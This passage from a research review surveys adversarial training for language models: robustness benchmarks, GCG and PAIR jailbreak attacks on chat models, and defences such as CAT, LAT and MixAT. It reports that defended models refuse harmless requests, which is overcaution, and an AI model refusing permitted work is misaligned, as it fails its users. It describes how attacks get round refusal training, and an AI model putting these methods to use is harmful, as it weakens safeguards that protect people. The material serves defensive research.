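The gains on SNLI and SciTail are about as small as those in BOSS. The gain on MedNLI is more than ten times as large, although medical text is much further from MNLI and the theorem gives no reason to expect help there. Pereira and colleagues see this as evidence that their method is especially useful outside the training domain. The paper reports one score per method and no spread between seeds, so the large gain could also be due to an unusually poor ordinary model. In tests of entailment in 15 languages after training in English, TAT raised average accuracy only from 80.9% to 81.7%.

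Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, ran each method on RoBERTa-large with three seeds and averaged the results separately for text from a shifted distribution and text meant to fool models. For shifted text, they averaged over five datasets for sentiment and seven for entailment. Most of these datasets come from new sources, but the entailment group includes HANS, and the sentiment group includes IMDB reviews that people edited to reverse their labels.

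| Training | Sentiment: shifted | Sentiment: meant to fool | Entailment: shifted | Entailment: meant to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.79% | 66.30% | 64.31% | 48.60% |
| FreeLB | 91.94% | 70.06% | 64.94% | 49.48% |
| SMART | 91.49% | 70.09% | 63.27% | 52.27% |
| R3F (random noise) | 91.79% | 69.13% | 63.54% | 50.29% |
| LP-FT | 91.85% | 72.48% | 64.70% | 48.82% |
| RoAST | 92.38% | 72.57% | 63.95% | 51.33% |

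LP-FT trains the new classification layer first and then the whole network, which helps preserve what the network learned in pre-training. It uses no perturbations. RoAST, the paper's own method, perturbs the embeddings and updates only a changing selection of parameters, favouring those that matter most for the task.

On shifted text, no method in the table beats ordinary training by more than 0.6 points, and SMART scores a point lower on entailment. FreeLB's differences from ordinary training are about as large as the variation between seeds. This is consistent with the idea that pre-training already gives RoBERTa-large much of what adversarial fine-tuning would add. These results do not support Jiang and colleagues' interpretation of SMART's slightly higher mismatched MNLI scores as a sign of its value in new domains.

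Kim and colleagues found that word substitutions did worse than embedding perturbations on shifted sentiment text. The word-level method scored 90.86%, nearly a point below ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues had also found substitutions worse than embedding perturbations in models trained on IMDB and MR and tested on Yelp.

Some results on question answering are more favourable. *Adversarial Training for Commonsense Inference* (2020) combined perturbations that raise the loss on the correct label with perturbations that change the model's own prediction. On out-of-domain questions, the combination beat ordinary RoBERTa-large by 3.6 points and SMART by 0.5, with about four times the training time. *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) compared ways of changing BERT's training data. Training on several sources improved question answering on every out-of-domain dataset and gave the best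 results under attack. Filtering the training data made the model less robust.

### Shortcut tests: HANS and contrast sets

HANS tests whether entailment models rely on three shortcuts. A model that uses lexical overlap assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so it would accept that "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" implies "The judge thanked the lawyer". With the other two shortcuts, a model assumes that a sentence implies any continuous stretch of its words, or any complete grammatical unit within it. *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains that the examples come from templates designed so that these shortcuts fail. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to test Llama 2.

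HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores about 50%. In Pereira and colleagues' test, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy from 55.4% to 62.0%, and TAT raised it to 65.8%. These are clear improvements, but both models still misclassify more than a third of the examples. It is also unclear why perturbing embeddings should discourage a model from relying on word overlap, since it leaves the word order and the overlap unchanged.

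Some of the improvement on HANS might come from learning the task better in general. Yuan and colleagues found that as models become more accurate on MNLI, their accuracy on other entailment datasets often falls at first and then rises. They suggest that models first learn easy cues such as word overlap and only later learn the task well enough to ignore them. A method that helped BERT learn the task better would improve its HANS score without targeting those cues.

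Training on better data seems to work well. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 generated from ambiguous MNLI examples and people then labelled. The model's accuracy on WANLI was only 78.3%, but it did not do notably worse on any part of HANS. Their models trained on older datasets scored at best 98.9% for lexical overlap and about 70% for each of the other two shortcuts.

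A contrast set consists of an original example and slightly edited versions with different correct labels. For example, changing "gripping" to "tedious" might turn a positive review negative. The usual measure, consistency, is the share of sets in which the model labels every example correctly.

Contrast sets test whether a model changes its answer after a small edit that changes the correct label. This is nearly the opposite of what FreeLB and SMART train for, which is keeping the same answer when the embeddings change slightly. A model can do both because even a one-word edit moves the embeddings much further than SMART's perturbations do. But there is little reason to expect stability under such small perturbations to help a model detect the word that changes the label.

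*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports error rates for six kinds of edit, each of which changes one entailment label to another. After training on contrast examples, which the paper calls adversarial training, the average error on the original contrast set fell from 16.8% to 9.4%. For some edits, the improvement was smaller on a new contrast set. For example, the error on edits that turn entailment into a neutral pair fell from 19.6% to 9.0% on the original set but only from 15.4% to 12.4% on the new one. Part of the gain therefore seems specific to the kind of examples in the original set.

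### Text written to fool a model

On BOSS, FreeLB barely changed T5-base's scores on text that people wrote to fool models, lowering them by 0.1 points on both ANLI and AdvQA. Ordinary T5-base scored 36.2% on ANLI, only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Model size mattered far more than FreeLB here, as a T5 model with more than ten times as many parameters reached 46.0%. SMART improved RoBERTa's ANLI scores in earlier tests, but those models had trained on ANLI examples.

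Kim and colleagues found larger gains on sentiment text meant to fool models, where FreeLB and SMART each added almost four points. This average covers human-written examples, texts from AdvGLUE, and texts that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models. Some of the texts were included because they fooled an ordinary RoBERTa model, so almost any change in training could look like an improvement. Randomly dropping words during training raised the average by 3.2 points, and LP-FT raised it by 6.2. On entailment, SMART gained 3.7 points, more than random noise or LP-FT did, which is better evidence that the method itself helps.

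### Are the usual test sets hard enough?

Small gains could also mean that the test sets leave little room for improvement. To check this, Gupta and colleagues collected pairs of training and test sets from 177 conference papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, and averaged the results over three seeds. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on its own domain and lost no more than three points on the other. For most of these pairs, even a small model met both conditions. They conclude that these pairs no longer measure robustness to new domains well, and that sentiment classification and entailment have fewer useful pairs than other tasks.

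By this standard, moving from IMDB to Yelp is too easy even for BERT. Ordinary BERT lost only about two points in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, so embedding PGD's small gain on Yelp is weak evidence about harder shifts. Ordinary BERT lost 3.5 points when Yi and colleagues moved it from SST-2 to IMDB, which is just outside the limit. It lost less than 1.5 points on their MNLI pairs, but accuracy on telephone calls was only 83%, so Gupta and colleagues would leave open whether such a pair is still useful.

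Results on shortcut tests and on text written to fool models vary by task in the same way. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on their own domain, the best result was 95.7% on edited IMDB reviews but only 49.6% on the third round of ANLI. Most datasets for checking claims and recognising paraphrases were also difficult.

Some experiments could show only small gains because their test sets were easy, but adversarial training does not seem to bring a large benefit on harder sets either. BOSS leaves far more room for improvement, since ordinary training scores below 70% on 14 of its 15 out-of-domain sets, yet FreeLB's average gain was still less than a point.

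## Adversarial training of large language models

Most of the results so far come from BERT, RoBERTa and similar networks, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. Many text classifiers are now language models with billions of parameters, which people either fine-tune on labelled examples or prompt with a description of the task. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by attacking and adversarially training classifiers whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

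### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and ten Pythia models, which share a design and a pre-training dataset. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a classification layer and fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

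| Task | What the classifier decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
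| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The attacks add a short string of tokens to the text instead of replacing words. The main one, GCG, uses the gradient to choose ten tokens, much as HotFlip uses it to choose swaps. BEAST adds 25 tokens without using the gradient, and a baseline adds ten random ones. The string usually looks like gibberish, so it is much less likely than a loose synonym to change the correct label. But these tests don't show how the models handle synonym swaps.

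Size alone did not reliably make the classifiers robust. On IMDB, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam.

In a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, every increase in size made the model harder to attack. The developers had already given these models safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it.

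### What adversarial training adds

Each round of adversarial training uses the current version of the model to attack 200 training examples and adds the results to a pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, with at most 800 from the pool and the rest clean. The attack grows stronger during training, from 8 search steps to 64.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, whereas word-level training often lowered it for BERT. This difference may arise because adding a string leaves the original text intact, so the label stays correct. But each clean test used only 500 examples, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point at 95% accuracy. Such a test could easily miss changes as small as most of FreeLB's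 gains on GLUE.

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack, and against GCG with twice as many search steps. Training on random strings was less useful. It lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and helped large ones even less.

How well the training protected models depended heavily on where GCG added its tokens. When GCG inserted them 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it put them at the start, the training did not reliably protect any model. The models had probably learned in part to ignore odd text near the end, which would help little against synonyms scattered through a review.

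### Compute for attack and defence

Attack success rises smoothly with the compute κ spent on each text. If ρ is the success rate, the curves that Howe and colleagues fitted have the form

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a log₁₀ κ + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. With a = 1, for example, it would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%, and one of 50% to 67%.

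A little adversarial training makes a large difference to these curves. For Pythia models on Spam, an attack using 0.0001% of the pre-training compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pre-training compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness but more compute in total, because each pass through a larger network takes more compute.

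Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted attack compute against training compute on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 at every model size. If a defender doubles the training compute, the attacker can therefore keep the same success rate with less than twice the attack compute. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute needed for an attack.

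This does not establish which side uses more compute overall, since the defender trains the model once and the attacker must run a new attack for every text. The curves also moved in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if this trend continues, but that extrapolates well beyond the 12 billion parameters of their largest Pythia model.

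### Continuous adversarial training

Searching for adversarial tokens is slow, which can make adversarial training impractical for models that generate text. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) returned to perturbing embeddings, citing FreeLB and SMART as precedents. They wanted chat models to keep refusing harmful requests even when attackers reword or extend those requests to get an answer.

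Their method, CAT, needs a harmful request x, a safe reply y ("Sorry, I can't do that") and an unsafe reply ŷ. It takes ten steps to find the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely, then minimises

½ E[ −log f(y | x + δ) ] + ½ E[ log f(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E_u[ −log f(y | x) ],

where f is the probability the model gives to a reply. The first term makes refusal more likely under the perturbation, and the second makes the unsafe reply less likely. The third is the ordinary loss on a set of harmless conversations, without which the model might learn to refuse everything. The second term has no lower limit and could dominate training, so a cutoff almost switches it off once it falls below a set value.

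Unlike FreeLB, CAT looks for a perturbation that produces a particular wrong answer, and it gives every token its own perturbation radius.

R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on requests altered with GCG, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to compute one adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses about 165.6 million passes and CAT about 234,000, a ratio of roughly 700. The paper's headline figure of 299 is the ratio between R2D2 and CAPO, a variant that limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour and so needs no harmless conversations. Part of the reduction in computation comes from training for fewer steps on smaller batches.

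In the table, each arrow points from the original model to the one trained with CAT. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10. PAIR is an attack that rewords the request.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 | 100% → 100% | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
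| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 | 97.5% → 95% | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly protected these models against added tokens, but much less consistently against rewording. It also lowered every MMLU and MT-Bench score, whereas FreeLB did not lower scores on most GLUE tasks. Each of the last three columns is based on 40 requests, so one request changes the score by 2.5 points.

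CAT seems to protect chat models against GCG better than small embedding perturbations protected BERT against TextFooler, but the tasks are different. A chat model can become harder to attack by refusing more often, whereas a sentiment classifier that called more reviews negative would lose accuracy on positive ones. Refusing harmless requests is therefore a chat model's closest equivalent to losing clean accuracy.

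That loss was large for Phi-3-mini, which after CAT refused about a third of a set of harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in training, such as "Tell me a story". After CAPO, the same model answered 90% of them and blocked every GCG and PAIR attack. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the requests. It refused to tell a story when given a command but agreed when asked politely, so it had evidently learned to react to the phrasing.

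General benchmarks can miss excessive refusals because they usually leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting to 5,700 MMLU questions, the R2D2 model refused 308, and a model of the same size trained with CAT refused 217.

Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but no perturbations gave no protection against GCG, so the perturbations are necessary. A single ascent step worked about as well as ten but lowered benchmark scores slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues did not compare adversarial perturbations with random noise like that used in R3F and NEFTune. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models.

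### Perturbing inner layers and paraphrases

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the vectors passed between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that these vectors represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might affect unwanted behaviour more directly. Splitting the network into a lower part h and an upper part g, they solve

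min over θ of Σ L( g( h(x) + δ ), y ), with δ chosen to minimise L( g( h(x) + δ ), ŷ ),

where y is again the safe reply and ŷ the unsafe one. In practice they perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own radius, along with the embeddings.

On Llama 2 7B, LAT took 9 times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The LAT model complied with 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 97.6% for the original model and 93.8% for R2D2. On Llama 3 8B, LAT cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9%. Compliance fell only from 100% to 99.8%, but the MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

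*MixAT* (2025) found a much larger side effect in the published Llama 3 LAT model. The model answered 63.6% of the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to provoke needless refusals, while the original Llama 3 answered 98.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues had used harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones, apparently an easier test.

The MixAT method itself combines both kinds of perturbation. In half of its training batches, it first paraphrases the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request. The possible inputs are therefore

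{ x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε },

a ball around each paraphrase instead of one ball around the original.

The next table shows the share of XSTest requests each model answered and the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded. The second measure is stricter than the average success rate across attacks, because different attacks succeed on different requests. All the trained models come from the MixAT experiments.

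| Training | Zephyr 7B: answered | Attacked successfully | Llama 3 8B: answered | Attacked successfully | Qwen2.5 14B: answered | Attacked successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CAT | 50.0% | 67.5% | 48.4% | 82.5% | 52.4% | 92.5% |
| LAT | 93.2% | 97.5% | 84.4% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0% | 77.5% | 84.4% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 85.0% |
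| MixAT | 74.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 40.4% | 15.0% |

Models trained with MixAT are far harder to attack than models trained on only one kind of perturbation. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B, some of this may come from refusing more, since the MixAT models also answer fewer harmless requests than the CAT models. Zephyr and Qwen2.5 32B are better evidence for combining perturbations, because their MixAT versions answer more harmless requests than their CAT versions and still resist more attacks. With Qwen2.5 32B, the MixAT model answered 47.2% of the harmless requests and failed on 7.5% of the harmful ones, while the CAT model answered 42.0% and failed on 82.5%.

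MixAT reduced the four models' general knowledge much less than their tendency to answer. MMLU scores fell by 0.4 to 2.1 points, while MT-Bench scores, which depend on replies in conversation, fell by 7 to 23 points out of 100. Training Zephyr cost about $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

Results for rewording attacks also vary between evaluations. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a PAIR success rate of 60% against the published R2D2 model, while the MixAT paper reported 7.5%. Against the published CAT version of Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues reported 10% and the MixAT paper 42.5%. The two papers therefore disagree about which defence works better against rewording, although both found that GCG almost never succeeded against either.

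### Do newer models still change their answers?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that rewording the input still changes the predictions of large models. These tests compare models rather than training methods, so they do not show how much adversarial training would help.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with neighbours from the same counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses. The attack has access only to the predicted label and can make at most 100 queries per text. The table gives its success rates against fine-tuned BERT and two newer language models.

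| Dataset | BERT, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | Gemma 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| Amazon | 15.5% | 6.5% | 21.8% | 34.9% |
| MR | 47.5% | 32.1% | 44.1% | 62.2% |
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 54.6% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 46.2% | 93.5% | 88.7% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 less vulnerable on every dataset, but on SST-2 it was still barely more robust than BERT, despite having more than ten times as many parameters. On Yahoo questions, changing about 1% of the words flipped most of the prompted models' answers, which suggests that the models had low confidence in the topic to begin with. As with TextFooler, some of the successful attacks may have changed the correct label.

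In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which take a task description and a text and return a choice or a score. They used the output of one such model, Jev, to search for edits to characters, words and whole sentences that would fool it, with methods including TextFooler. At least one edit fooled Jev on 93.9% of the SST-2 reviews it had originally classified correctly. To check that the edits preserved the correct label, they also counted only those for which two other language models still gave it, which lowered the figure to 73.5%.

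The same edits caused five other decision models to make errors on 65% to 78% of reviews before the label check and 17% to 39% after it. These figures come from only 50 reviews, and a search aimed at each model directly would probably have found more errors. The success rate also depended on the task, and was only 3.3% when Jev had to select the right software function for a request.

By contrast, *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits such as synonym substitution "barely move" Jev. According to Lan and colleagues, that benchmark uses fixed edits and queries Jev once for each, whereas their search adapts to Jev's scores and needs only one success among many attempts. A model can handle most substitutions and still be fooled by a few that an attacker can find.

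Paraphrasing without a search has a smaller effect. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 language models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each paraphrased five times by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15% to 30% of questions. Most models lost accuracy, but their ranking hardly changed. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were more consistent (correlation 0.79).

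Overall accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing changed the accuracy of four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, by at most 2.6 points. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes partly cancelled out.

More capable models are more robust to heavier rewriting. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) disguised maths problems as programming tasks at three levels of difficulty and tested how accurately classifiers identified the type of request. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5 classified 98%, 98% and 64% correctly, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano 93%, 64% and 34%. A lightweight trained classifier got 12% right at the easiest level and almost none at the others.

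Prompted classifiers are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions, a problem that a fine-tuned BERT model doesn't have. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled work tasks by whether AI could automate them. When the researchers reworded the instructions but not the task descriptions, between 84.3% and 88.7% of the labels stayed the same.

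## Why adversarial training can cost accuracy, and why it can add it

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs by about eight points, and CAT lowered the general benchmark scores of every chat model tested. Yet FreeLB and SMART raised most of RoBERTa's GLUE scores. Several theories explain either the losses or the gains. They make different predictions about the effects of perturbation radius, the amount of training data and pre-training, so the text experiments can partly distinguish between them.

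### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on a simple artificial dataset, making a classifier robust to adversarial examples unavoidably lowers its accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but if η = 3/√d (0.03 for 10,000 weak features), their average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

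The adversary may change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06 here. This is far too little to flip the first feature, but it is enough to shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the distribution they would normally have for the opposite label.

The bound on accuracy is easiest to derive if the weak features together always indicate the correct label on clean data. They then conflict with the first feature only when that feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Suppose a classifier follows the first feature in a share s of conflicts. This costs it 0.05s of clean accuracy, so 99% clean accuracy requires s to be at most 0.2. Under attack, the weak features always indicate the wrong label. The classifier is right only if the first feature is right and the classifier follows it, which happens at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time. In general, a classifier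 with clean accuracy 1 − δ has

accuracy under attack ≤ δ p / (1 − p).

With 96% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack is limited to 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable first feature scores 95% with or without an attack, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier produces such a classifier. More data would not recover the lost clean accuracy. The limit applies only if the attack radius is at least 2η, enough to reverse the weak features, and if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong.

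Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that this adversary changes the correct label, and the odds support their objection. In an attacked example, the first feature usually favours the original label by 19 to 1, while the weak features typically favour the other label by tens of millions to one. Someone who knew how the data were generated and saw only the altered example should therefore choose the other label.

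Tsipras and colleagues compare models' judgements with people's. A model may beat people on a benchmark by using brittle features that people ignore, and it loses that advantage if training makes it ignore those features too. Text classifiers probably use such features, since changing "film" to "films" can flip BERT's prediction. It is unknown how much of BERT's clean accuracy depends on them.

### Too little data

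Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies all its training images correctly, even under attack. The network is therefore large enough to be both accurate and robust on those images, and it loses accuracy only on new ones.

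They reproduced this in a small problem where the inputs are nearly always whole numbers and the correct output is the nearest whole number. Ordinary training finds a straight line, which fits the whole numbers after a few examples. Adversarial training also requires the output to stay constant when the input shifts slightly, so the model must learn a staircase. The staircase generalises poorly with 40 examples, but better than the line with 25,000. If the correct output is the same for every input, the robust model is a flat line, and adversarial training helps at every sample size. It also helped on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, especially when there were few training images.

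Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model less accurate. For example, a linear model might have three weights whose true values are (1, 0, c). One training example, (0, 0, 1), determines only the third weight, and choosing the smallest weights that fit gives (0, 0, c). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, c). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is wrong by 0.5.

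Whether this helps depends on how much the features vary. If the first two both have variance 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second instead has variance 4, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25. The problem disappears once the examples cover every direction.

Their remedy, robust self-training, labels extra images with a normally trained model, then trains adversarially on all the images. With 500,000 unlabelled images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. But normal training with the same extra images reached 96.4%, so adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 without the extra images. A variant that only penalised changes in the predictions on the extra images, much as virtual adversarial training does, reached just 83.2% clean accuracy.

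The training method may cause part of the accuracy loss. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports large gaps between training and test accuracy for three robust training methods on images. Adding dropout narrowed the gap for two of them and raised test accuracy with and without an attack. BERT and RoBERTa already use dropout in fine-tuning, which might be one reason they lose less accuracy.

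### The cost in images today

Image classifiers still lose accuracy on clean images when they are made more robust. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the average loss was 4 to 14 points. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, likewise describe the drop as significant and as an obstacle to practical use. Their method trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked ones, and regularly averages the two sets of parameters.

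Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training seems to bring no gain in robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified under only a tenth of the usual perturbation. Weakening the training perturbations for these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, whereas weakening them for the other images made the network much less robust. Using the same perturbation radius for every example may therefore reduce accuracy unnecessarily, although the paper still presents the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as an unsolved problem.

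### Wrong labels

Word substitutions can make labels wrong, which doesn't happen in the staircase or linear examples. TextFooler, for example, changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". If training keeps the negative label, the classifier learns to ignore the word that made the review negative. This does more damage than random labelling errors because the attack targets the words on which the prediction depends.

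Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that adversarial training lowers accuracy even with unlimited data if the perturbations are large enough to change the correct output. Small embedding perturbations largely avoid this problem. Mislabelled examples, where a word substitution changes the correct label, explain only part of the accuracy lost in word-level training.

### A penalty on sensitivity

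The simplest explanation for a gain is that adversarial training with a small radius makes the loss less sensitive to the input. Miyato and colleagues chose their perturbation by treating the loss as linear near each text. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used the same approximation to work out what training on that perturbation minimises. The worst perturbation has length ε and points along g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so the linear term g·δ equals ε‖g‖ and

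max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖.

Small-radius adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the gradient g, weighted by the radius ε. If the limit on the perturbation applies to each coordinate separately, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute values of g's entries instead. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves the same result for other norms. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that Drucker and LeCun proposed the Euclidean version in 1991 to improve generalisation, long before adversarial images became a concern.

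In the logistic example from the background section, the gradient has length 0.310 × 2.236 = 0.693. With a radius of 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.371 + 0.069 = 0.440, close to the true value of 0.446. With a radius of 1, the formula gives 1.064, but the true value is 1.649, so the approximation fails for large perturbations.

Random noise points along the gradient as often as against it, so the first-order change in loss averages to zero and only the effect of curvature remains. In the logistic example, noise with a typical length of 0.1 raises the average loss by about 0.0027, roughly 1/28 of the adversarial increase of 0.075. Longer noise can match the adversarial increase.

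A mild penalty stops a model from reacting to accidental details of its training examples, but a heavy one makes it ignore useful differences. The clean accuracies that Tsipras and colleagues measured on MNIST follow this pattern. The Euclidean training radius is in brackets.

| Dataset | Normal training | Small radius | Medium radius | Large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 99.41% (0.5) | 99.24% (1.5) | 97.79% (2.5) |
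| CIFAR-10 | 92.20% | 91.77% (0.08) | 88.38% (0.31) | 75.75% (1.25) |

The gain on MNIST is only ten images out of 10,000 and may be chance. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest radius brought no gain.

The penalty also applies only at the training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. This gap resembles the overfitting that Zhu and Rao saw when they trained BERT with FreeLB for 100 epochs.

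### Robustness and the gap between training and test loss

Zhu and colleagues justify FreeLB with a theorem from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. Divide all possible labelled examples into K cells before seeing the training data. A learning method is robust in their sense if any new example in the same cell as a training example has a loss within c of that example's loss. With probability at least 1 − q, the average test loss then differs from the average training loss by at most

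c + M √( [ 2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/q) ] / n ),

where n is the number of training examples and M the largest possible loss. The first term covers differences within a cell. The second, as in the out-of-domain theorem of Yi and colleagues, covers the chance that the training examples fill the cells unevenly.

The bound is useless for a model like BERT. With RTE's 2,500 training examples, it exceeds M once there are more than 1,803 cells. Splitting 11 embedding coordinates in half makes 2,048 cells, and a single token has at least 768 coordinates. In general, the number of cells grows as (C/r)ᵏ for data with k dimensions, where r is the cell radius and C is a constant (*Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, 2020). *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) derives a much tighter bound that depends on the training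 sample.

Even a tight bound would limit only the gap between training and test loss, and a model can have a small gap because it does badly on both. For example, the certified IMDB classifier of Jia and colleagues classified 86% of its training reviews and 81% of its test reviews correctly.

Robustness around the training examples doesn't guarantee a small generalisation gap either. The CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on all its training images but misclassified 12.7% of clean test images. If the attacks found every weakness, those misclassified images must lie outside the balls around training images of the same class. Xu and Mannor's condition requires robustness across whole cells, which is far more than PGD or FreeLB enforces, so their theorem doesn't predict FreeLB's gains, though it is compatible with them.

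### Perturbations that stay realistic

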